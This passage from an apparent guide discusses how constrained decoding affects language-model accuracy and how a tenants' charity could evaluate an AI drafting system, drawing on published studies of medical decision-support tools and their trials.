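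In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues argued in *Constrained Decoding* that masking does no harm in itself, and offered a proof. It relies on three main assumptions:

- The prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without masking.
- The correct answer is one that the form allows.
- A correct answer in the wrong form counts as wrong.

The proof uses the earlier result that masking divides the correct answer's probability by the permitted share at each step. No share can be greater than 1, so the probability can't fall. It rises if, at any step of the correct answer, the mask removes a token the model might otherwise have written.

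The two-step example satisfies these assumptions. Suppose the valid text starting with B gives the tenant the correct deadline, 24 March, and the one starting with A gives 15 March. Without masking, the model gives the correct deadline 9% of the time, the wrong one 9% of the time and unusable text 82% of the time. With masking, it gives the correct deadline 10% of the time and the wrong one 90%.

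The proof holds, because 10% is more than 9%. But the charity would be worse off with masking, because a program can reject an unusable draft and ask for another, whereas a well-formed letter with the wrong date might reach the tenant. Discarding invalid drafts and retrying would have produced the correct letter half the time. So the proof shows that masking is at least as accurate as a single attempt without it, but not that masking is the best way to get a valid answer.

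The third assumption affects how to read the paper's experiments. On school maths problems, masking and a rule requiring a whole-number answer raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 0% to 86.7%. Galeone and colleagues found that the same model wrapped all its JSON answers in code markers on this test, but that 88.4% of those answers were right. Much of the apparent gain therefore probably comes from counting correct but wrapped answers as wrong. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a project willing to use wrapped answers needs a schema that allows them, or the second assumption fails.

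The proof also doesn't rule out the losses that Reddy and colleagues reported. They judged the unmasked answers only on correctness, regardless of form. If masking starts with the first token, it can change the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Nguyen and colleagues agree that restricting the reasoning could help or hurt.

For the charity, the second assumption is the easiest to break by accident. Suppose the schema requires a date for the return of the last key, and a tenant's letter doesn't mention keys. The correct entry is "not stated", but the mask allows only a date, so the model has to make one up. Every field that depends on the tenant's letter needs a permitted value for missing information.

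A well-chosen restriction can also improve accuracy. In another test, models had to join the last letters of four names. When Llama 3 8B reasoned in free text first, enforcing the format alone left its accuracy at 53.6%, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one published example, the model's reasoning correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y, but its answer was "aaday", which the restriction changed to "aady". The four-letter rule used a fact about what a right answer looks like, which is the kind of knowledge an expert can supply. The charity's equivalent would be the deposit skill's limit on how early a deadline can fall, although that would still allow 15 March.

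### Reasoning first, formatting second

If part of the problem is that a model has to reason and fill in a form at the same time, it may help to separate the two. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and enter the answer in a form with a single field. With masking from the start, the model wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it wrote a free draft first and filled in the form with the draft in its context, it gave the correct answer, 14.

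In the two-step example, a draft would help by changing the probabilities before the mask applies. A model that has just written out a solution and now has to put it in JSON is much more likely to start with a brace even without the mask. The total probability of the permitted tokens is then closer to 1 at each step, so masking distorts the distribution less.

The table shows accuracy on the 500 maths problems.

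| Model size (billion weights) | Free text | Masking from the start | Free draft, then masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5 | 45.6% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7 | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 8 | 39.2% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14 | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Writing a draft before filling in the form helped every model, but none got back to its free-text score. The 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models recovered less than half of what they had lost. On easier school problems, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for the smallest model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for the largest. The model that fills in the form can be smaller than the one that writes the draft, so the second step need not take much compute.

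Lee and colleagues got better results from a similar method. Their models first answered in free text, without being told of a format, and a second call put the answer into the required form. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly reduced it in two. In most cases, the models did about as well as in free text or better. On the science questions, some scored up to eight points higher than in free text, even though reformatting an answer shouldn't make it more correct. The second call may have corrected some mistakes, or the grading program may have missed some right answers in the free text.

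Many current models can also reason in a hidden scratchpad before they answer. When models used it for both structured and free-text answers, the structured answers scored from 3 points below free text to 8 points above it, averaged over the four formats. In the writing test, the scratchpad did not eliminate the loss of quality, but a second call recovered part of it for most of the models.

A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* describes a method that uses fewer tokens, in which the model reasons freely and the software starts masking partway through the same call. Choosing when to start is difficult. The researchers first used an opening brace as one of the signals, but braces also appear in mathematical working, so masking sometimes cut the reasoning short. Accuracy on school maths was over 30% lower than with a version that waited for the token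 marking the end of the answer. The version that waited added only 5 to 20 tokens.

In their October paper, Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with reasoning inside a JSON field. On the task of joining last letters, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside the field and 71.0% when it reasoned first. The newer Qwen3.5 9B scored 88.9% inside the field and 92.8% when it reasoned first. Qwen3 8B was an exception and did slightly better inside the field, at 79.6% against 76.4%.

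The charity could have its model list the relevant dates in free text before filling in the form, and keep the list out of the tenant's reply. If everything has to go in one form, the field for the key date should come before the field for the deadline. Otherwise the model has to write the deadline before it has identified the date the deadline depends on.

### Valid form and correct content

An answer can follow the required form and still give the wrong deadline. Chavan (2026) scored form and content separately in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, testing five models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 14 tasks, such as copying details from a receipt or choosing the right software commands for a request. The content score runs from 0 to 1, and the masked results below come from XGrammar, one of the two masking programs tested.

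| Model | Valid form, no masking | Valid form, masking | Content, no masking | Content, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Masking fixed every error of form, and content scores rose too, partly because the scoring was so strict about form. Without masking, two models wrote the receipt's prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, where the schema required a number. They scored 0 for content, although a person would have understood the price. With masking, they scored 1.

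A mask can't detect the errors that remained. One task required two commands, a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B produced only the search, and masking didn't change this because the schema accepted a list with one command. A stricter schema could have required both, but that would not have guaranteed a useful email. Llama 3.2 1B produced both commands under masking and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue".

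Chavan designed the tasks himself, and there were only 14, so the difference between 92.9% and 100% is a single task. The two errors are still instructive because no check of form would catch them, regardless of the number of tasks. In a charity form, similar errors would be leaving out the question about keys or writing only "Contact your landlord" under "What to do next".

A correct field can also hide faulty reasoning. *Thinking Before Constraining* gives an example about dancers who keep swapping partners. The model correctly answers that Bob ends up with Helga, but its second step gives both Bob and Eve the wrong partners. If the charity's form records the end of the tenancy and the date of the last key as well as the deadline, a caseworker can check the dates the deadline depends on.

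Masking also takes time, though how much depends on the software. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar slowed most of the five models by less than 4%, while Outlines slowed four of them by 9% to 13% and needed several seconds to prepare each new schema. Galeone and colleagues, using a different set-up, found that answers took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as with no required format.

### The charity's reply as a letter and as a form

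Consider again the tenant whose tenancy ended on 1 March and whose landlord got the spare key back on 10 March. Suppose she also mentions that she needs the deposit for the rent on her new flat. Both replies below are invented. A good free-form letter might read:

*I'm sorry you're still waiting for your deposit when you have rent to pay on your new flat. Your landlord has until 24 March to return it, because his 14 days started on 10 March, when he got the spare key back. If you demand the money before then, he can refuse. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 24 March, reply to this email and we'll help you write to him.*

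The same reply as a form with a free paragraph might look like this:

| Field | Where the value comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| End of tenancy | The model copies it from the agreement | 1 March |
| Last key received | The model copies it from the letter, or enters "not stated" | 10 March |
| Basis for deadline | The model picks from a list | Count from last key |
| Deadline | The date script calculates it | 24 March |
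| Explanation | A program inserts the lawyers' text | If any tenant still had a key when the tenancy ended, the landlord has 14 days from the day he got the last key back. |
| Personal note | The model writes it freely | I'm sorry you're still waiting when you have rent to pay on your new flat. Please don't demand the money before the deadline. If it hasn't arrived by then, reply to this email and we'll help you write to him. |

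With the free letter, the lawyers lose most of the control and some of the ease of checking. They can't be sure that the next draft will include the reason or the next step. The letter contains two dates, and a program looking for the deadline could pick the wrong one. To check the deadline, a caseworker has to read the whole letter and work out the date herself.

The form loses the connection between the parts. The tenant can read her deadline and why it applies to her in one sentence of the letter, but with the form she has to match a general rule to the dates above it. A program could arrange the fields into a letter, but the explanation would still be general, like one in a leaflet.

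The form also has no room for facts the lawyers didn't expect. Suppose the landlord says the key arrived on 10 March, but the tenant has a delivery receipt for 7 March. The form accepts only one date for the key, so it can't show the disagreement. In a free letter, the model could at least mention the receipt. The lawyers could add "disputed" to the permitted values and have the system pass such letters to a caseworker, but they will only think of that after seeing such a case.

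The note is a free paragraph, so it keeps some of the letter's warmth but also some of its risks. The deadline field could be correct while the note tells the tenant to demand her money today. The charity could mask digits in the note so that it can't contain a second date, but the note could still include the word "today". A caseworker should therefore read the note before sending the reply, to check that it doesn't tell the tenant to act before the date in the deadline field.

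## Testing whether the system helps its users

The charity's form makes a deadline quicker to check, but the lawyers don't yet know whether caseworkers who use it send better replies, or whether more tenants get their deposits back. They can find out with three kinds of test. It makes sense to start with the cheapest and safest, which is to try the system on old letters, because a system that gets their dates wrong should never reach a tenant.

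| Test | What the charity would do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-graded sample | Lawyers grade the system's replies to old letters | Mistakes that arise when people supply the facts and use the answer |
| Trial with intended users | Caseworkers answer letters with and without the system, and lawyers grade the results | Whether better replies change anything for tenants |
| Outcomes in normal work | The charity counts the deposits that tenants get back with and without the system | Small benefits, rare harms and the reason for the result |

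### Expert-graded samples outside medicine

HealthBench is a test of the first kind, and so is GDPval, which OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations in nine sectors. GDPval's tasks, such as writing legal briefs and preparing sales forecasts, take a professional seven hours on average. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When GDPval launched in September 2025, they rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time across 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Later models passed 50%, and the best reached about 74%.

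The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, *GDPval-AA v2.1*, which ranks models against one another on the Elo scale used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Under the usual Elo formula, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the three are nearly tied. These scores don't measure how often any of the models would beat a professional.

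GDPval also gives the model most of the information it needs. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes the tasks that models handle well as discrete, well-defined projects with all the necessary context supplied. A GDPval task about deposits would probably include the tenancy agreement and the date the last key was returned, while the charity's caseworkers often have to find out that a key exists.

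### The same models alone and with people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much users affect the results. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

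The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in a participant's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
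| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, whichever model they used. Those without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, which they did in about 43% of all answers.

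The models identified relevant conditions about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but only 69% of the time on average in conversations with participants. The rate then halved in participants' final answers, which was the larger drop. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Only slightly more of the conditions that participants listed were correct (38.7%).

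Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants added symptoms later. In another pair of conversations, two people described a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain.

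The researchers also tried a cheaper test, with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores on each scenario did not predict people's scores. A team that tested only with simulated users would have greatly overestimated how well people would do with the system.

The researchers collected their data in 2024 and tested models from that year. Newer models may ask more of the right questions, but Bean and colleagues leave open whether better medical scores will help real users. The scenarios also made it easier for the model to do well alone, because doctors had already put every important symptom into the text. The charity's test letters would give the model the same advantage if the lawyers tidied them up first, so the charity should use tenants' original emails.

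### Reviewers who read the notes and doctors who saw the patient

Even experts' grades can depend on what the experts have seen. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a model as a second opinion for community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The model's instructions included the clinics' rules, such as when to test for malaria. In each of 660 visits, a health worker examined the patient, wrote a care plan, read the model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then saw the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so no patient's care depended on the model's advice.

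The health workers liked the feedback. They changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%, and said the model had improved care in 95% of the encounters they rated. They reported a mistake by the model in only 0.5% of encounters, although 56% of the workers said in the final survey that it sometimes made errors. They had to write an explanation to report a mistake, which may have discouraged them from doing so.

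The on-site physicians rated both versions of each plan without knowing which was which. A software fault fixed the order of the plans in the first weeks, so the researchers compared only the 450 rated pairs from later visits. The physicians found an error in 64.2% of the unassisted plans. Assistance lowered this by 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6, so a fall of more than about four points is unlikely. The share of plans missing a medication fell by 2.5 points from 38.3%, but useless tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

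Academic physicians who read only the records gave higher ratings than the on-site physicians did for the same patients. They reviewed 59 patients, with two reviewers for each.

| Effect of assistance | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Plans that could cause short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
| Plans that could cause long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
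| Net preference for the assisted plan as less harmful | +25.4 points | −7.1 points |

All the reviewers' figures are statistically significant and none of the on-site physicians' are, but some of the differences between the two groups could still be due to chance. A rough calculation from the standard errors puts the 12-point gap on errors just within the range of chance and the 32-point gap on preference outside it. The 59 patients are also not typical, because the researchers picked those whose plans the on-site physicians had rated as especially harmful or very different in quality.

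Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic reviewers saw a large benefit in treating it. The on-site physicians may have thought it had little to do with why the patient had come, or doubted that the patient would keep up the treatment. The clinics' instructions to the model made high blood pressure a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart trouble. Yet in the one response that Abaluck and colleagues print, for a patient with a joint problem, the model puts blood pressure first. If this was common, the academic reviewers may have been rewarding the model for not following its instructions.

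Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The model led health workers to order 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, with one positive result in each group. They also ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative. Of 49 patients with anaemia, the physicians tested only four, and the health workers would have tested four without the model and five with it. Seeing the patient evidently gave the physicians information that the notes lacked, but their decisions were still an imperfect standard.

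The charity must also choose who judges the letters. A lawyer who reads only the draft may prefer a longer letter that covers more possibilities, while a caseworker who has spoken to the tenant may know that the landlord has already offered to pay. The charity could ask both, and check the dates in the draft against the tenancy agreement.

### A trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Kenya that followed patients after they left the clinic. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private network where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have access to a tool called AI Consult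 and 51 to work without it.

AI Consult used GPT-4o with instructions that reflected Kenya's national treatment guidelines. It read the notes as the clinician typed and returned a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The clinician could accept, change or ignore the advice.

Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had the tool phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two family physicians independently judged each reported event, also without knowing whether the patient's clinician had the tool.

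| Result | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool reduces treatment failure.

The adjustment reverses the direction of the result. The odds of treatment failure were 102 ÷ 4,591 with the tool and 94 ÷ 4,560 without it, a raw ratio of 1.08, which slightly favours working without the tool. The adjusted model accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, and the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without, and another contributed 90 with and 585 without. If the clinics where more patients had assisted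 clinicians had more treatment failures in general, the raw figures would hide a benefit. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which supports the adjustment, but a result that changes direction when adjusted is still weak evidence of benefit.

The trial could also easily have missed a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians may ignore. An odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a fall from 2% to about 1.5%. Detecting that would take about 40,000 patients under the trial's own assumptions about statistical power and clustering. The researchers' advisers estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect an effect on rarer events such as deaths and hospital admissions. There were 33 such events in this trial, and independent reviewers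 attributed none of them to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

The tool improved the records. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the assisted clinicians' diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher, with odds ratios of 1.74, 1.68 and 1.71. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The groups did not differ significantly in prescribing malaria drugs or antibiotics for fever, and their patients were equally satisfied.

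The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered only 28.4% of these decisions justified. These ratings suggest that clinicians failed to use good advice, though the Nigerian results are a reason for caution, because these reviewers had not met the patients either.

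An earlier study at Penda also found clearer improvements in records than in patient outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the notes, the reductions were 19% and 22%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant.

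Most organisations will have too few cases to detect a small improvement in a reasonable time. Suppose 60% of the charity's tenants get their deposits back within two months, and the system might raise this to 65%. Detecting that reliably would take about 1,470 cases in each of two groups. If the charity handles 500 cases a year, the trial would last almost six years, and the charity would have changed the model several times by then. The charity should count returned deposits anyway, mainly to catch a large fall. For everyday decisions, it will have to rely on how often caseworkers send a correct and complete reply.

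### Separating expert knowledge from the model

None of these trials shows what expert knowledge contributed. In Kenya and Nigeria, the model's instructions included experts' rules, but the researchers compared assistance with no assistance, not with the same model without the rules. Bean's team tested general models with no added medical guidance. Comparing Bean's result with the other two wouldn't show what expert knowledge contributed either, because the users, tasks and outcomes all differed.

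Two trials in China address the question more directly because local people helped to design the systems. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), residents and researchers played each other's roles while developing and refining a health chatbot. According to *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, the developers' own account of the trial, the chatbot improved health awareness and the quality of consultations among more than 2,100 participants. The programme also included online lessons beforehand, which the developers credit with teaching people about their health as well as about the chatbot. The overall improvement therefore can't be attributed to the community's contribution to the design.

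The second system interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a referral report. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use it alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it, so this trial also compares assistance with none. In a separate simulation, the researchers compared the co-designed version with a model fine-tuned on local consultations. The fine-tuned model reproduced the shortcomings in local care that the project was meant to correct. This is a sensible warning about training on ordinary practice instead of experts' standards, but the Oxford trial shows how poorly simulated patients can predict real ones.

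The charity could separate the two effects with four groups of caseworkers. These results are invented.

| | Without the lawyers' written rules | With the lawyers' written rules |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 70% correct and complete replies | 82% |
| Model | 74% | 86% |

Comparing only the first and last groups would credit the system with 16 points, but the full table shows that the rules add 12 of them and the model adds four. A charity with these results might do best to print the rules on paper first, then decide whether the model is worth its cost. The model could still be worthwhile if it saves time, so the charity should also record minutes per letter.

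It should assign whole caseworkers to a group, as the Kenyan researchers did with clinicians, because someone who has learned to ask about keys will keep asking. But letters that the same person handles tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information:

effective number of letters = total letters ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of letters per caseworker and ρ is the correlation between results from the same caseworker. With 12 caseworkers, 50 letters each and ρ at 0.05, the charity's 600 letters give about as much information as 174 independent ones. With only three caseworkers in each group, one unusually careful person could also decide the result.

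The Nigerian design suits a small organisation better. Each caseworker writes a reply, reads the system's suggestion and revises the reply. A lawyer then grades both versions blind, so each caseworker is compared with herself. To measure the effect of the lawyers' rules, the charity could randomly vary whether the suggestion comes from the model with the rules or without them. Caseworkers would gradually learn the rules from the suggestions, so this comparison works only in a short trial. The design also tests the system as a second opinion, and the results may not predict how people behave when the system writes the first draft.

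### Tracing a failure to its cause

When a tenant receives a bad reply, the charity needs to know what to fix. The cause may be missing knowledge, poor judgement by the model, the form of the answer or the way people used the system. The charity can usually tell these causes apart if it has kept the tenant's messages, everything in the model's context, the model's draft, the letter it sent, and the versions of the model and instructions. A colleague then works backwards from the letter through a series of yes-or-no questions and stops at the first "yes".

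| Question | Cause if the answer is yes | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Was the draft right and the letter wrong? | Misuse | Change what the caseworker sees, or how the charity trains her |
| Does the model answer correctly in free text with the same context? | Wrong form | Add a field or a permitted value |
| Does it answer correctly once somebody adds the missing rule or fact? | Missing knowledge | Write down the rule, repair the search or ask the tenant |
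| Is it still wrong with everything it needs? | Poor judgement | Add a worked example or a script, or try another model |

The model's wording varies from run to run, so one success could be luck, and the colleague should repeat each check about ten times. If the draft was right in three runs out of ten before a change and nine out of ten after it, the change probably caused the improvement.

Abaluck and colleagues used a swap like the one in the third row. They suspected the model gave poor advice because health workers had recorded too little about their patients. To test this, they kept each health worker's plan, replaced her description of the patient with the physician's, and asked the model for feedback again. Its advice on laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's decisions, but its other advice hardly changed. The model still made more than one recommendation per patient that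 would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Missing information was therefore only part of the problem, unless the physicians' notes were also incomplete.

The changes the health workers adopted were only slightly better than the model's recommendations as a whole. Of all the changes the model recommended, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those the health workers adopted. Having people review every suggestion offers little protection if they can't tell which ones are good. Both figures rely on GPT-5 to classify the recommendations and on the physician's plan as the standard.

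If tenants talk to the system directly, a better starting point is the four questions Bean and colleagues asked about each conversation: whether the first message contained enough information, whether the whole conversation did, whether the model's suggestions were accurate, and whether the user followed them. If neither the first message nor the whole conversation contained enough information, the system should probably be asking more questions.

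Suppose a caseworker sends a letter giving 15 March as the deadline, and the landlord replies that he got a key back on 10 March. The model's saved draft also gave 15 March, so the caseworker didn't introduce the error. The model gives the same date when it answers in free text, so the form didn't cause the error either. Then a colleague notices that the tenant had sent two emails and the caseworker had pasted in only the second. The tenant had mentioned the key in the first. With both emails, the model gives 24 March in all ten runs.

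In the table's terms, this failure is missing knowledge, but another rule about keys would not help, because the model already had one. The charity has to find out where the fact was lost. Here the caseworker left it out while copying, so the cause is also misuse, and the best fix is to load the tenant's whole correspondence automatically. If the tenant had never mentioned the key, the fix would be to ask her about it.

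Misuse usually has causes besides carelessness, as Penda's experience with AI Consult illustrates. Clinicians had to press a button to get feedback from the first version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the tool run automatically, but deciding when it should run raised two problems that more medical knowledge would not have fixed. The developers first considered running it when the patient moved to another room, such as the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. In testing, they also found that dismissing one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. Korom and colleagues report solving this by changing when the tool ran.

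### Retesting after each change

A repair can break something that used to work, so the charity needs to test the system on the same set of letters after every change. The set should include past failures, rare cases such as shared tenancies, and a random selection of routine letters, because almost any repair would look good if it were tested only on past failures.

The charity should have the old and new versions answer the same letters, then count the letters that only one version answers correctly. Suppose that, out of 200 letters, the new version correctly answers 12 that the old one got wrong, but gets four wrong that the old one got right, for a net gain of eight letters, or four percentage points. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to four would still occur about 8% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive at best. The lawyers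 should also read the new version's answers to the four letters it got wrong. If one of those answers would lead a tenant to demand her deposit too early, they should fix the problem before anyone uses the new version.

Making one change at a time helps the charity tell which change caused a result. But the charity also has to test the complete version it plans to release. Each of the changes in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had looked beneficial by itself.

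A new model needs the full set of tests, even if it is generally better. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its previous version of GDPval, although Astra did better on HealthBench Professional. By the usual Elo formula, that gap means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 steps per task against Sol's 45, which may partly explain its lower score. An organisation that switched to Astra for office documents because of its medical scores might have got worse documents.

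Some changes need to be tested with caseworkers as well as on test letters. If the charity rewords a warning or moves the deadline to the top of the screen, the model's drafts stay the same, but caseworkers may read them differently. Watching a few caseworkers answer five letters each would expose most serious problems. Penda learned by watching clinicians that its threshold for red alerts was too low. The tool kept interrupting them about missing details in a patient's history. Clinicians may start to ignore a tool that does this, so Penda raised the threshold.

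Users can also change when the system doesn't. During Penda's earlier study, the share of assisted visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes, although Penda had also adjusted the tool during the first part of the study. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such a tool might instead erode clinicians' skills. The charity could check for this by having each caseworker answer a few letters without the system every few months. If a caseworker no longer asks about keys without the form to remind her, she'll also miss them when the system is down.
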